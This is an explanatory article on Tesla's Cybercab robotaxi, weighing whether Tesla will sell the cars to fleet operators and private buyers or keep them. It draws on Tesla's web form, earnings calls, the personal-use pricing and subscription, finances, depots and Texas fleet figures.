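# Tesla's plan to sell Cybercabs to fleet and transport operators

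## What Tesla has said it will sell, and to whom

The Cybercab is a small, driverless electric taxi with two seats. Tesla, the American carmaker run by Elon Musk, builds it at a factory near Austin, Texas, without a steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger can't take over in an emergency. Software does all the driving and relies on cameras alone. Tesla's rivals Waymo and Zoox also use radar and lidar (a laser-based sensor), as The Texas Tribune reported on the day the first Cybercabs went into service.

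According to Teslarati's *Tesla hints its already prepping for Cybercab fleet orders*, which cites documents Tesla filed with regulators, the car weighs 3,113 pounds and can travel roughly 290 to 300 miles on its 48-kilowatt-hour battery. Its one motor, at the front, produces 219 horsepower. Tesla is betting that two seats are enough. Lars Moravy, its vice president of vehicle engineering, told investors on the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that more than 90% of the miles people travel by car involve two passengers or fewer, Teslarati reported. That figure covers all driving, including commutes, so it is only a rough guide to what taxi passengers want. Tesla also runs ordinary Model Y cars as taxis and can send one to a family of four, but a company that owned only Cybercabs would have to turn the family away.

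A robotaxi is any car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. Tesla also uses Robotaxi, capitalized, as the name of its service and app, which started in Austin in June 2025 with cars that still had a steering wheel and, at first, a safety driver. By early September 2026 the service had spread to five more cities in Texas and Florida. The Texas Tribune reported that the monitoring site RobotaxiTracker had counted more than 200 Tesla cars working there without a safety driver, compared with more than 4,000 for Waymo in 14 cities.

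### The jobs in a robotaxi business

Most of the confusion about Tesla's plans comes from mixing up the five parts of the business. The first is building the car, and the second is supplying and updating the software that drives it. The third is owning the car, which means paying for it up front and bearing the loss if it stands idle or drops in value. The fourth is fleet servicing, which means parking, charging, cleaning and repairing the cars every night. The fifth is selling rides through a ride-hailing platform, the app and dispatch system that match passengers with cars and collect the fares. Whoever runs the platform can keep a share of each fare, called the platform fee.

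One company can do all of these jobs, as Tesla has tended to prefer, but they can also be divided among several. Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026), a transport newsletter, sketched one way Tesla might do this. Tesla would build the cars, supply the driving software and run the app, while independent fleet owners would pay for the cars and bear the risk of keeping them busy. Axios inferred this arrangement from what Tesla had published. Tesla had not described it and did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

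When Tesla says it will sell Cybercabs, it could mean fleet sales or personal-use sales. In a fleet sale, the buyer intends to carry paying passengers, which would bring new companies into the taxi business. A personal-use sale is closer to an ordinary car sale, except that the buyer may not earn money with the car unless Tesla agrees.

### What Musk promised before there was a car to sell

The idea that Tesla's customers would own the taxis predates the Cybercab. In 2019 Musk said he believed Tesla would have a million robotaxis on public roads by the end of 2020, according to *Tesla Cybercab*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on the car. Observers guessed that he meant to convert cars Tesla had already sold. Tesla would not need to sell taxis under that plan, because a software update would turn an owner's Model 3 into one, and the owner would share in the fares. Nearly six years after the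 deadline, Tesla counted a little over 200 cars working without a safety driver, and it was running them itself.

By 2022, Musk was arguing inside Tesla that its next vehicle should be a robotaxi. Moravy and the executive Franz von Holzhausen recommended building two vehicles on a common platform, a cheap mass-market car and a robotaxi with no steering wheel. Musk had reluctantly accepted by that September.

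Musk showed the Cybercab to the public in October 2024, at an event called "We, Robot." He promised that private buyers would be able to own one for less than $30,000, as Hogan recalled two years later in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*. Fortune (2024) noted that he did not specify whether Tesla would manage the taxi service itself or sell cars to companies or individuals who would. He suggested that somebody who drives for Uber or Lyft today might one day look after a fleet of cars "like a shepherd to a flock." This is the earliest of these statements in which a third party handles several taxis at once. But Musk spoke only of managing the cars and taking care of them, which does not require owning them, so the remark does not show that he already planned to sell to fleet operators.

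Three months later, Musk returned to the older idea of people renting out their own cars when they weren't using them. Fortune (2025) reported that he hoped people would be able to add their Teslas to the fleet in 2026 while they were away on vacation, and that he compared the cars to "Airbnb inventory." As of September 2026, customers still could not do this because they had not received the software that would let their cars drive with nobody watching the road.

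Tesla met the target Musk set in 2024 of starting Cybercab production before 2027. On its call for the first quarter of 2026, Tesla said production had just begun and told investors to expect it to be very slow at first and rise steeply toward the end of the year, according to EVwire's transcript. That same week, Tesla expected its ride-hailing network to reach Phoenix, Las Vegas and three cities in Florida before the middle of the year, Quartz (2026) reported, but in September the service still ran only in Texas and Florida.

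### The September form

On September 3, 2026, Tesla sent dozens of Cybercabs onto the streets of Austin and held an invitation-only launch party that evening. (Axios dates the official commercial launch to September 4.) Also on September 3, Tesla added a page to its website headed "Help us build our Robotaxi network."

The page had a web form. Applicants gave their name, email address, phone number, company name and the region where they wanted to deploy. They ticked one or more boxes: "Cybercab fleet vehicle purchasing," mobility hubs and infrastructure, event collaboration, or other. Tesla promised that a representative would follow up with anyone who had a commercial interest. Teslarati called it the first official channel for commercial purchases of the car.

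This form is the closest thing to an offer of fleet sales that Tesla has published about the Cybercab, but it falls well short of one. Tesla did not give a price or a delivery date, or say how it would divide fares with a fleet owner. Axios identified the price and the fare split as the details missing from the pitch. The form committed neither Tesla nor applicants to anything. A company can publish a form like this to find out whether a market exists before deciding whether to serve it.

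The form has fields for a company name and a deployment region, which make sense only if Tesla had businesses in mind. Its heading refers to "our" network, which suggests that Tesla expected outside owners to run their cars on Tesla's app rather than a rival's. Investors and operators had already been discussing that arrangement, in which Tesla would collect a platform fee, and Teslarati reported that some well-known people had said publicly they would buy fleets if Tesla allowed it.

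The box for hubs, or depots, suggests a second kind of partner, one who might never own a taxi. Jason Maxwell, an entrepreneur, told Axios that he wanted to build a chain of depots called Fleetport, each with overnight storage for 100 to 250 robotaxis, fast charging, cleaning and basic maintenance. He meant it for people who buy seven, ten or twenty Cybercabs and have nowhere to put them. Maxwell had no partnership with Tesla and had not started construction, so his plan is evidence of eager interest in Tesla's page but not of Tesla's own intentions.

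These plans were far ahead of Tesla's deployment of the Cybercab. When Axios wrote about the form on September 9, Tesla was authorized to run only 45 Cybercabs without a driver in Texas.

### The earnings call of October 21

Seven weeks after the launch, Tesla's executives took questions from investors on the company's third-quarter results. The Cybercab came up indirectly, in a question about when Tesla would deliver unsupervised Full Self-Driving, which needs nobody to watch the road, to customers' cars. The version that owners can subscribe to today, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), requires a person ready to step in. The executives said the unsupervised version would come in the middle of 2027. In April, Quartz had quoted Musk's answer to the same question as "probably Q4" of 2026, so the date had moved back by two quarters in six months.

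In *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, an article for the electric-vehicle site Electrek, Dow (2026) quoted Moravy as saying that Tesla was "trying to get Cybercabs to customers by the end of this year." Moravy said that every car from the Texas line was going into Tesla's own fleet for the moment, but that as the company grew, it would mainly deliver autonomous vehicles to customers, and the Cybercab would be the first. Tesla would start small, learn about "delivery and ownership and fleet management," and then scale up.

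Moravy said only that Tesla was trying to sell or deliver the car by the end of the year, but several outlets then reported that it "will" do so.

Musk softened the plan further when he told investors that the Cybercab would primarily be "transport as a service," and that the Model 3, the Model Y and the Roadster were more the cars people would want to own. "The vast majority of the Cybercab stuff will be essentially Tesla-owned," he said, as quoted by Hogan. Hogan found this different from the vision he was used to hearing from Musk, who had earlier talked of cars that pay for themselves.

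Moravy expected Tesla mainly to deliver autonomous vehicles to customers, while Musk expected Tesla to keep most of them. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Moravy was talking about Tesla's whole range over several years, and Musk about the Cybercab alone. Dow also saw a tension between Musk's remark and the September appeal to fleet buyers. That tension is real but easy to overstate. Tesla says its factory can build up to 125,000 Cybercabs a year. If Tesla built that many and kept 90% of them, it would still have 12,500 a year to sell, three times the size of Waymo's fleet in September. At the volumes of late 2026, however, keeping the "vast majority" leaves very few for outside buyers.

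### Who the buyers were supposed to be

Reporters disagreed about which buyers Moravy meant. Moon (2026), in *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year*, reported for the technology site Engadget that Tesla planned to sell the cars to "other transport companies." Hogan, writing for InsideEVs, said they would go to private customers, and Dow wrote of consumers. Potter also described sales to private customers in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*, writing for Motor1 that Tesla wanted Cybercabs in customers' driveways. Lemonde (2026), in *Tesla devrait commencer à vendre des Cybercabs d'ici la fin de l'année*, reported for the French-language site Ecolo Auto that, according to Tesla, private buyers would get the car in limited numbers.

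In the answer as Dow and Hogan quote it, Moravy said "customers" and did not mention transport companies or private individuals, so both accounts are interpretations.

As of October 22, private buyers were the better guess, with moderate confidence. The September form supports Engadget's reading, and Moravy did list fleet management among the things Tesla hoped to learn about. But that phrase fits private owners too, because somebody has to keep track of driverless cars scattered across a city's garages, whoever bought them. The context also favors private buyers, since the question was about cars that ordinary customers own, and Musk's follow-up compared the Cybercab with Tesla's other models as a car to have at home.

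Potter added that Tesla first suggested selling to outside buyers at the September event in Austin. Musk had promised private buyers a price two years earlier, so this is true only of fleet sales, and only if the form counts.

### Invitations for personal use

Three weeks later Tesla showed that it wanted individual buyers first. In *Tesla starts taking Cybercab orders for personal use*, Moon (2026) reported on November 14 that Tesla was inviting select customers to buy the car for themselves. In October, Moon had reported that the cars would go to transport companies.

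Tesla priced the Cybercab at $29,990, plus $299 a month for an Autonomy Subscription, without which the car will not drive. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale*, reported both figures for Fox Business and said Musk thought the monthly fee was too high. Tesla had promised in 2024 that the car would cost less than $30,000. The purchase price meets that target, but the subscription adds $3,588 a year.

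Under the terms of sale, owners may not earn money with the car unless Tesla agrees. The November offer is therefore a personal-use sale, unlike the fleet purchasing on the September form.

In October, Dow had asked what anyone would do with a car that has no steering wheel while Tesla's unsupervised software for customers was still at least half a year away. Under the offer, Tesla will let the Cybercab drive itself only in certain mapped parts of cities, much as its Robotaxi service does, so buyers won't be able to use the car anywhere else.

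At Tesla's annual shareholder meeting on December 3, Musk said the company would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month, with broader sales to follow sometime in 2027. Levin reported the remarks for InsideEVs that evening in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*, and noted that this would be the first sale to the public of a self-driving vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. A federal investigation into how Tesla decided that the car meets safety standards was still open.

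As of December 3, Tesla had not yet sold any Cybercabs, and part of the product was unfinished. Musk told shareholders that Tesla was still working on the software an individual owner needs to avoid getting a Cybercab stuck with no way to rescue it. He expected it in "a week or two." When one of Tesla's own taxis gets stuck, Tesla's staff move it remotely, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), a report on a small British news site. A private owner has no such staff, and neither would a fleet owner unless Tesla supplied the service or the tools. The software therefore matters as much to companies that might buy fifty Cybercabs as to a person who buys one.

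If Tesla delivers those few cars by December 31, it will have met Moravy's year-end target as he worded it. The cars will have gone to a handful of buyers Tesla picked, under terms that by default keep those buyers out of the taxi business.

An investor at the meeting who wanted to own a Cybercab asked about it. Musk was discouraging, saying "the taxi life is a hard life" because passengers sometimes do unpleasant things in the cars. He then described a future network that owners could add their cars to or remove them from as they liked, and compared it to Uber and Airbnb. In January 2025, he had compared much the same idea to Airbnb and hoped to have it running in 2026, but this time he gave no start date.

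## The case for selling to independent fleet owners

Besides cars, a taxi service in dozens of cities needs parking close to passengers, enough electricity to charge a whole fleet overnight, people to clean up after riders, and money to pay for all of this before the fares come in. If Tesla sold Cybercabs to fleet owners, they could supply these things while Tesla kept the driving software and the app. Tesla could instead keep every Cybercab and collect every fare, but it would then have to arrange and pay for the rest itself. Axios concluded that the fastest way for Tesla to build a massive ride-hailing network could be to have thousands of other businesses help pay for it.

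### How a fleet sale would probably work

Tesla has not published terms for fleet owners. The steps below combine Axios' sketch with the terms Tesla offered individual buyers in November.

1. A company orders, say, twenty Cybercabs and pays Tesla for them, with its own money or a loan.
2. It finds somewhere to park and charge them, on its own lot or in a rented depot. The cars have to stay inside one of Tesla's service areas, the mapped zones where they may drive themselves.
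3. It pays Tesla the monthly Autonomy Subscription on each car, and Tesla supplies and updates the driving software.
4. It makes the cars available on Tesla's Robotaxi app. When a passenger asks for a ride, Tesla's dispatch system sends one of the cars and collects the fare.
5. Tesla keeps a platform fee and passes the rest of the fare to the owner.
6. The owner's staff, or a contractor's, clean, charge and repair the cars. The owner pays for this work, and it takes the loss if the cars have had a slow week.

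Tesla has confirmed parts of the plan. It builds the car, supplies the software, runs the app and charges individual buyers for the subscription. In September, it used a form to invite interest from fleet buyers.

The rest is inference. The owners' role comes from Axios, and the platform fee comes from the investors and operators Teslarati mentioned. Tesla has not said that it would charge such a fee, or that fleet owners would pay the same subscription as individuals. They might pay no subscription at all, since Tesla could include that charge in the platform fee. At the December shareholder meeting, Musk talked about a network that owners could add their cars to, which fits this arrangement but doesn't settle any of its terms.

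### How Tesla would get paid

If Tesla did charge all three, the money would arrive at very different times.

| Payment | When Tesla receives it | Per car | For 100,000 cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sale price | Once, by delivery | $29,990 | $3.0 billion |
| Autonomy Subscription | Every month after the first | $299 a month | $359 million in a full year |
| Platform fee | After each paid ride | Not announced | Not announced |

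Tesla set the two known prices for personal use. It could give fleets a volume discount or charge them more, because a car that earns money is worth more to its owner. Each $1,000 change in the price would change the total for 100,000 cars by $100 million.

Potter reported in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* that buyers pay a non-refundable $1,000 deposit for a place in the production schedule and that the first month's subscription comes with the car. The balance is presumably due at delivery, so Tesla would have the full $29,990 sale price before the car carried any passengers.

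The platform fee would come last, and it is the only one of the three that depends on how busy the cars are. If Tesla kept a hypothetical 20% of fares, the fee would bring in more than the subscription on any car that earned over $17,940 a year in fares, or about $49 a day. A taxi that earned less than that would be doing badly, so in a healthy network the fee would probably be larger than the subscription.

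The sale may be the least profitable part of the deal for Tesla. The company has not disclosed what a Cybercab costs to build. It earned a gross margin of 18.1% on its cars in the third quarter, excluding regulatory credits, according to KSL's *Tesla posts surprise positive cash flow on lower-than-expected AI spending*, a Reuters report. At that margin, Tesla would make a gross profit of about $5,400 on each Cybercab. It probably makes less on early cars, because a new production line starts slowly. Five years of subscription payments would bring in $17,641, more than three times as much, although Tesla would have to cover the cost of the software and any remote help out of that. The subscription price could also fall, since Musk has already said $299 is too high, as Sinkewicz reported.

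In April, Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that the company now emphasizes Full Self-Driving "as a product and vehicle as only the delivery mechanism" (Tesla, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). He was talking about Tesla's ordinary cars, which a person can drive without the software. His reasoning applies even more strongly to the Cybercab, which won't move without it. If the profit is mostly in the software and the app, Tesla has less reason to care who owns the car.

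### What 100,000 cars would mean for Tesla's finances

Axios suggested that fleet owners could help Tesla shift billions of dollars in vehicles and infrastructure off its balance sheet. At list price, 100,000 Cybercabs would cost $2.999 billion. For a fleet of its own, Tesla would pay only the cost of building the cars, which would be about $2.5 billion if the 18.1% margin applied.

The list price does show how much more cash Tesla would have after selling the cars than after keeping them. Tesla pays to build them either way, so selling 100,000 Cybercabs would leave it with $3.0 billion more, whether each one costs $20,000 or $35,000 to make. In exchange, Tesla gives up the owners' share of the fares for as long as the cars last.

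The $3.0 billion in proceeds from 100,000 Cybercabs would cover 15% of Tesla's minimum forecast for 2026 capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as factories, computers and taxis. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B*, reported that Tesla's October filing forecasts capital spending "in excess of $20 billion" for the year, down from the more than $25 billion it had forecast since April. Tesla spent $13.01 billion in the first nine months.

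Selling 100,000 Cybercabs would bring in about 1.6 times Tesla's free cash flow for the first nine months of the year. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital spending. Tesla reported $1.44 billion for the first quarter, minus $1.09 billion for the second and $1.53 billion for the third, a total of $1.88 billion.

Even the $1.88 billion makes Tesla's finances look slightly stronger than they were. KSL reported that analysts had expected the company to burn $4.92 billion in the third quarter, and Tesla did better largely because it spent less than planned. Lambert found that changes in working capital, roughly the timing of bills and customer payments, also added $2.59 billion to the quarter's cash. Without them, free cash flow would have been about minus $1.1 billion. At the end of September, Tesla also owed $3.67 billion for equipment and construction it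 had already booked.

Tesla could use the money, but it's harder to argue that it needs it. Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the October filing, shows $17.9 billion in cash and $27.6 billion in short-term investments on September 30, together fifteen times the list price of 100,000 Cybercabs. Tesla also had $4.0 billion of cars on its books that it leases to customers, so owning billions of dollars' worth of vehicles would be nothing new. If fleet owners leased their Cybercabs from Tesla instead of buying them, those cars could also stay on its balance sheet, and the cash would arrive only in installments.

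Factory capacity also limits the revenue from these sales. If Tesla sold all 125,000 Cybercabs it says it can build in a year, it would take in about $3.7 billion at list price, less than a fifth of its capital spending this year.

The argument is stronger over a longer period. In July, Taneja said that capital spending would grow for the next two or three years, CFO Dive reported. He first named expanding the Robotaxi fleet, then producing Optimus (Tesla's humanoid robot), a semiconductor plant, solar factories and computers for AI. All of these draw on the same cash, and the taxis are probably the easiest to get somebody else to pay for. A fleet of a million, the number Musk once promised for 2020, would cost its buyers $30 billion at today's price, about two-thirds of Tesla's cash and short-term investments. Outside money would make a difference at that scale.

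### Depots and risk

These sums leave out depots and chargers, for which neither Tesla nor Axios has given a cost. Jason Maxwell's proposed Fleetport depots would each hold 100 to 250 cars, so 100,000 Cybercabs would fill 400 to 1,000 of them. Maxwell plans six, all opening in 2027, near airports in Austin, Oakland, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. As of September, he had identified possible sites but had not raised money from institutions. Four of the six cities are outside Texas and Florida, the only states where a privately owned Cybercab will be able to drive itself at first.

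Partners may help Tesla most with finding depot sites, because Tesla can't solve that problem just by spending more. A depot has to be close to passengers, or the cars waste miles driving empty. It also needs zoning approval, permits and a large power supply, and Axios noted that building this infrastructure can take years. Hundreds of local companies, each searching in a city it knows, could well find sites faster than one team in Austin.

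Fleet sales would also move some of Tesla's risk to the buyers. An idle taxi loses money for its owner, and Axios pointed out that demand for robotaxis is still uncertain. The owner also loses if better hardware makes the car obsolete, as has already happened to Tesla's customers. Tesla once thought that cars with its Hardware 3 computer would be able to drive unsupervised, but Musk told investors in April that they could not, because the computer has only an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth. Tesla was offering discounted trade-ins to customers who had bought the self-driving software for those cars, and it planned to offer replacement computers and cameras. Tesla still bore some of the cost because it had sold the cars with a promise about what they would do, and it is making much the same promise with the Cybercab.

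### The comparison with Amazon

Axios suggested Amazon's Delivery Service Partner program as one possible model. More than 4,000 independent businesses deliver packages for Amazon through it. Amazon provides the customers, technology, logistics network and other support. The partners run fleets of Amazon-branded vans and hire the drivers.

Delivering packages is expensive and takes a lot of labor. Amazon's delivery partner program let it build an enormous network without employing every driver or owning every van. To deliver more packages in a city, Amazon could add a partner, who would recruit drivers and find replacements when they called in sick. Tesla could divide the work with fleet owners in a similar way.

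The program also shows the danger of depending on one powerful company. Some of the partners have recently banded together to push Amazon for a better deal, Axios reported, although Amazon says that the great majority of them are doing well and making a profit. Even a profitable partner can have little bargaining power, though, because it can't easily take a fleet of Amazon-branded vans to another customer.

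A Cybercab owner could be in an even weaker position, because the car stops working without Tesla's software. Twenty Cybercabs cost $599,800 at list price. Axios warned that an entrepreneur might invest hundreds of thousands of dollars and then see Tesla change the economics or expand its own competing fleet almost overnight. This risk is also a problem for Tesla, because buyers who see it will want a lower price, a long contract or a guaranteed share of fares before they commit, and any of those would reduce what Tesla gains from selling.

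The comparison with Amazon fails because managing drivers is most of what an Amazon partner does, and a Cybercab doesn't have one. Servicing a fleet still takes people, but far fewer, because one cleaner can get through many cars in a night while every van needs its own driver all day. A Cybercab owner would therefore contribute mainly money, which Tesla already has and can probably borrow more cheaply than a company with twenty cars. Tesla could also get local labor without selling any cars by hiring contractors to service its own, as Waymo does with a Lyft subsidiary in Nashville.

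Amazon's partners also had packages to deliver, whereas Tesla would be asking companies to buy cars for passengers who might not turn up. Musk told investors in April that the limiting factor in expanding the Robotaxi service was "rigorous validation," making sure that the cars were completely safe, and fleet owners can't do that work for Tesla. Until Tesla opens new service areas, selling to more fleet owners would only put more cars into the same parts of Texas and Florida.

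## The case for Tesla keeping the cars

Tesla says it plans to keep nearly all of its Cybercabs. When Musk told investors in October that the car would mainly be "transport as a service," he meant that Tesla would sell rides and keep the vehicles. StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language record of the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, already lists "transport as a service" as a new business model that Robotaxi and the Cybercab would introduce.

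On July 22, between those two calls, a Bank of America analyst asked Musk whether Tesla would offer its rides through other ride-hailing companies to keep the cars busier, or keep Robotaxi fully vertically integrated, with Tesla doing every job itself. Musk said he expected Robotaxi to be vertically integrated, like the rest of Tesla (Tesla, 2026). He saw no need for partners because he thought more people would want rides than Tesla could serve.

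That answer doesn't rule out selling to fleet owners, because the analyst was asking about companies like Uber, which would bring passengers, not about who should own the cars. Tesla could sell Cybercabs to hundreds of fleet owners and still match every passenger with a car on its own app. Six weeks after that answer, Tesla put up the form asking companies whether they wanted to buy. Musk's October remark that the "vast majority" would be Tesla-owned is better evidence of what he intends.

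### What Tesla gives up when it sells

Tesla has to build the car and supply the software whether it sells the car or keeps it, so those costs don't affect the comparison. If it sells a Cybercab at the personal-use price and collects the Autonomy Subscription for five years, it receives $47,631, plus any platform fee. If it keeps the car, it receives all of every fare but has to pay for parking, charging, cleaning and repairs.

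Keeping the car therefore makes Tesla more money if the owner's share of the fares, minus those running costs, exceeds $47,631 over the five years, or about $26 a day. A fleet owner would have to clear the same amount to get its money back, ignoring interest and the car's value at the end. So if Tesla can run a Cybercab as cheaply as a buyer can, any car that would make a profit for the buyer would make more money for Tesla if Tesla kept it. Tesla could recover some of the difference by charging fleets more, but no fleet will pay a price that takes away all of its profit.

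Tesla might still sell cars to get use of a buyer's depot site or to get the cash sooner. It might also sell because it expects the cars to earn less than the buyer expects, and a careful buyer would want to know whether that was the reason.

Musk's demand forecast strengthens the case for keeping the cars. If passengers are waiting for every car Tesla can put on the road, each one it sells is a busy taxi whose fares go mostly to someone else. On the same call, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, said the cars were in "mostly continuous operation," whereas people use their own cars for perhaps a couple of hours a day. But a taxi can drive continuously and still be empty for much of the day, and Elluswamy didn't say what share of the miles was paid.

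Musk's pay no longer gives him a reason to prefer sales, either. His 2025 award, which shareholders approved with about 75% support, has milestones for 20 million vehicles and a million Robotaxi deployments, according to EVwire. In a footnote to its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), Tesla says the vehicle count, then 9.2 million, includes unsupervised Robotaxis placed into commercial operation as well as cars delivered to customers. A Cybercab that Tesla keeps and operates therefore counts toward the 20 million just as a sold one does.

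### Safety and the power to stop the cars

In July Musk said that reliability was the only real constraint on Robotaxi's growth. He called the work the "march of nines", in which each step, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99% reliable, means cutting failures by a factor of ten. He also said that if Tesla injured even one person, it would make headlines worldwide and regulators would immediately clamp down.

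The clampdown would probably hit the whole network, whoever owned the car. This gives Tesla a reason to go slowly that a fleet owner doesn't fully share. A company with twenty Cybercabs and a loan to repay wants them earning money this month. Tesla's chief financial officer, Taneja, said on the July call that Tesla wanted to sort out software and operational problems "in a smaller fleet in a controlled manner" before deploying large numbers.

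If Tesla discovered that its cars misjudged a certain kind of railroad crossing, it could stop its own fleet immediately, change the software, and try the new version on a few cars before sending the rest back out. In December, Musk told shareholders that complicated rail crossings and especially dangerous intersections were reasons to expand carefully, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克警告Cybercab风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's report on the meeting.

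Tesla would find it easier to stop or fix cars it owns, mostly for commercial reasons. Sold Cybercabs will also depend on Tesla's software, so Tesla should be able to stop or update them just as quickly. But when Tesla stops its own cars, it loses the fares, whereas a fleet owner whose cars are stopped still has loan payments and depot rent, and would have good reason to ask for compensation. A hardware fault would be harder still to handle, because Tesla would have to get the cars back from many owners instead of calling them into its own depots.

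Going slowly also has drawbacks. In July 2025 Musk forecast that Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to about half the US population by the end of that year. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (June 2026) reported that the service had fallen far short of that.

### Rescue and cleaning

The most concrete reason for Tesla to keep the cars today is that only its staff can rescue them when they get stuck. Musk told shareholders that this was why Tesla had been a little slow to sell the Cybercab. Tesla's team drives a stuck car by remote control, and he said it would be dangerous to open that function to everybody on the internet, 凤凰网 reported.

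The unfinished tool may also be the most temporary reason. Musk expected the owners' version within weeks, and fleet owners might not need it, since Tesla's staff could rescue their cars for a fee. The unfinished tool justifies a delay, but it doesn't explain why Tesla would want to keep the "vast majority" of Cybercabs for good.

Cleaning could be a longer-lasting reason for Tesla to keep the cars. At the same meeting, Musk said every sort of bodily fluid somehow ends up on the seats. Pappas (2026) pointed out in *Musk Says Passengers Do 'Unspeakable Things' In Tesla Cybercabs* that a robotaxi has no driver to watch passengers. A passenger who gets a filthy Cybercab will blame Tesla, whose app sent it, and probably won't know that another company owns it.

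Tesla can't risk many such rides. Condon (2026), in *‘A Storm of Cybercabs’*, cited a February Pew survey in which seven in ten American adults said they were "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 7% were "extremely" or "very" comfortable. Running its own depots would let Tesla decide how often to clean the cars and when to take one out of service. It could instead set standards by contract and inspect the owners' depots, but it would then have to catch the owners who skimped.

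But owning the cars doesn't guarantee a good ride. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) describes a September passenger whose short trip in a Tesla-owned Cybercab took over an hour because Tesla did not let the car use highways.

In a related argument, Hogan says that charging, cleaning, maintenance and matching cars with demand are all easier when the vehicles are dedicated taxis, like those of Tesla's competitors. He was writing about private owners who lend out their cars between errands, and it is a good argument against relying on them. It is much weaker against selling to fleet owners, because their Cybercabs would also be dedicated taxis.

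### Tesla's own service in late 2026

By November 19, Tesla was carrying passengers in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. Tesla also ran a service in the San Francisco Bay Area, where each car had a supervising driver because of California's rules.

Cybercabs had started in Dallas by then, in the month Elluswamy had given on the October call. Only Austin and Dallas had Cybercabs, and the other cities had Model Ys. Kothari lists Miami as already open in November, but Modern Robotics & A.I. cites local reporting that the service would arrive there on December 10. The December date may be for Miami's first Cybercabs.

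Tesla's autonomous fleet in Texas grew quickly over the autumn. On September 4, it had 420 registered vehicles, 45 of them Cybercabs, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*, which cited Reuters. By November 17, it had 1,507, including 773 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys, according to state records reported in IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Waymo had 1,321 in Texas on the same date, although it was far ahead nationally in September. Tesla added 285 Cybercabs on November 26 alone, bringing its Cybercab total to 1,107.

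In *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, Hale (2026) reported on November 29 that riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 registered cars. Riders don't record every car they see, so the number in service was probably higher, and some of the newest cars had been registered for only three days. Still, Tesla seems to have had several hundred Cybercabs waiting to start work. Tesla can afford that, but a fleet owner would be paying for cars that earned nothing.

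The miles grew even faster:

| Date in 2026 | Miles driven since the service began | What Tesla counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 22 | More than 380,000 | Unsupervised miles |
| September 4 | 1 million | Unsupervised miles |
| September 30 | About 2 million | Unsupervised miles |
| December 3 | More than 10 million | "Autonomous" miles |

The September 30 figure comes from *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Tencent report on Tesla's quarterly results, and the December figure comes from the shareholder meeting. The change in wording matters because "autonomous" miles could include miles driven in the Bay Area with a person at the wheel. IT之家 reported that in Dallas alone, Tesla's cars drove 608,130 miles without a safety monitor between January 22 and October 18.

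Even if all 10 million miles were unsupervised, the fleet averaged about 125,000 miles a day between the end of September and December 3, or roughly 80 miles a day for each of the 1,507 cars registered in Texas in mid-November. This average is rough because the fleet was growing, but a taxi in "mostly continuous operation" ought to cover far more. Either many of the cars weren't in service yet, or the ones in service spent a lot of time parked.

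Tesla's published counts of cars and miles don't show how many people it takes to watch and rescue the cars. If one person can look after fifty cars, remote help costs very little per ride. If one person can look after closer to three, Tesla still has much of the labor cost of an ordinary taxi company, and it would want fleet owners to pay their share.

### The two models compared

The right-hand column assumes that a fleet owner's cars would take passengers through Tesla's app, as Axios supposed. Tesla has not confirmed those terms.

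| | Tesla keeps the car | Tesla sells it to a fleet owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays for the car | Tesla, at the cost of building it | The fleet owner, at $29,990 if the personal-use price applies |
| Who bears idle time | Tesla | Mainly the fleet owner; Tesla loses only its platform fee |
| Who bears loss of value | Tesla | The fleet owner |
| Who services the car | Tesla or its contractor | The fleet owner or its contractor |
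| Who sets fares | Tesla | Probably Tesla |
| Who keeps the passenger relationship | Tesla | Tesla, through the Robotaxi app |
| When Tesla records revenue | Ride by ride, over the car's life | The sale price around delivery, the subscription monthly and the platform fee ride by ride |

A fleet sale would move the costs and most of the risk to the buyer while leaving Tesla in charge of prices and passengers. If Tesla cut fares in Dallas to win passengers from Waymo, the fleet owner would take most of the loss on each ride. Lower fares might fill enough empty cars to leave the owner better off, but Tesla would decide whether to take that risk and the owner would bear most of it.

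The difference in revenue timing will hardly matter at first. Selling 1,000 Cybercabs would add $30 million to a quarter's revenue, about 0.1% of the $28.0 billion Tesla reported for the third quarter.

### Which cars would get the rides

Tesla could keep the vast majority of its Cybercabs and still sell some to outside owners. Condon reported that Musk eventually hopes to add hundreds of thousands of customers' ordinary Teslas as part-time taxis.

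There is a good economic argument for Tesla owning only some of the cars. Taxi demand varies by the hour, so a company that owns enough cars for Friday night will have many parked on Tuesday morning. Tesla could own the cars that stay busy all day and let other people supply the extra ones. That works well for someone whose car would otherwise sit in a garage, but it is a bad deal for a fleet owner, who would have paid full price for the cars that spend the most time idle.

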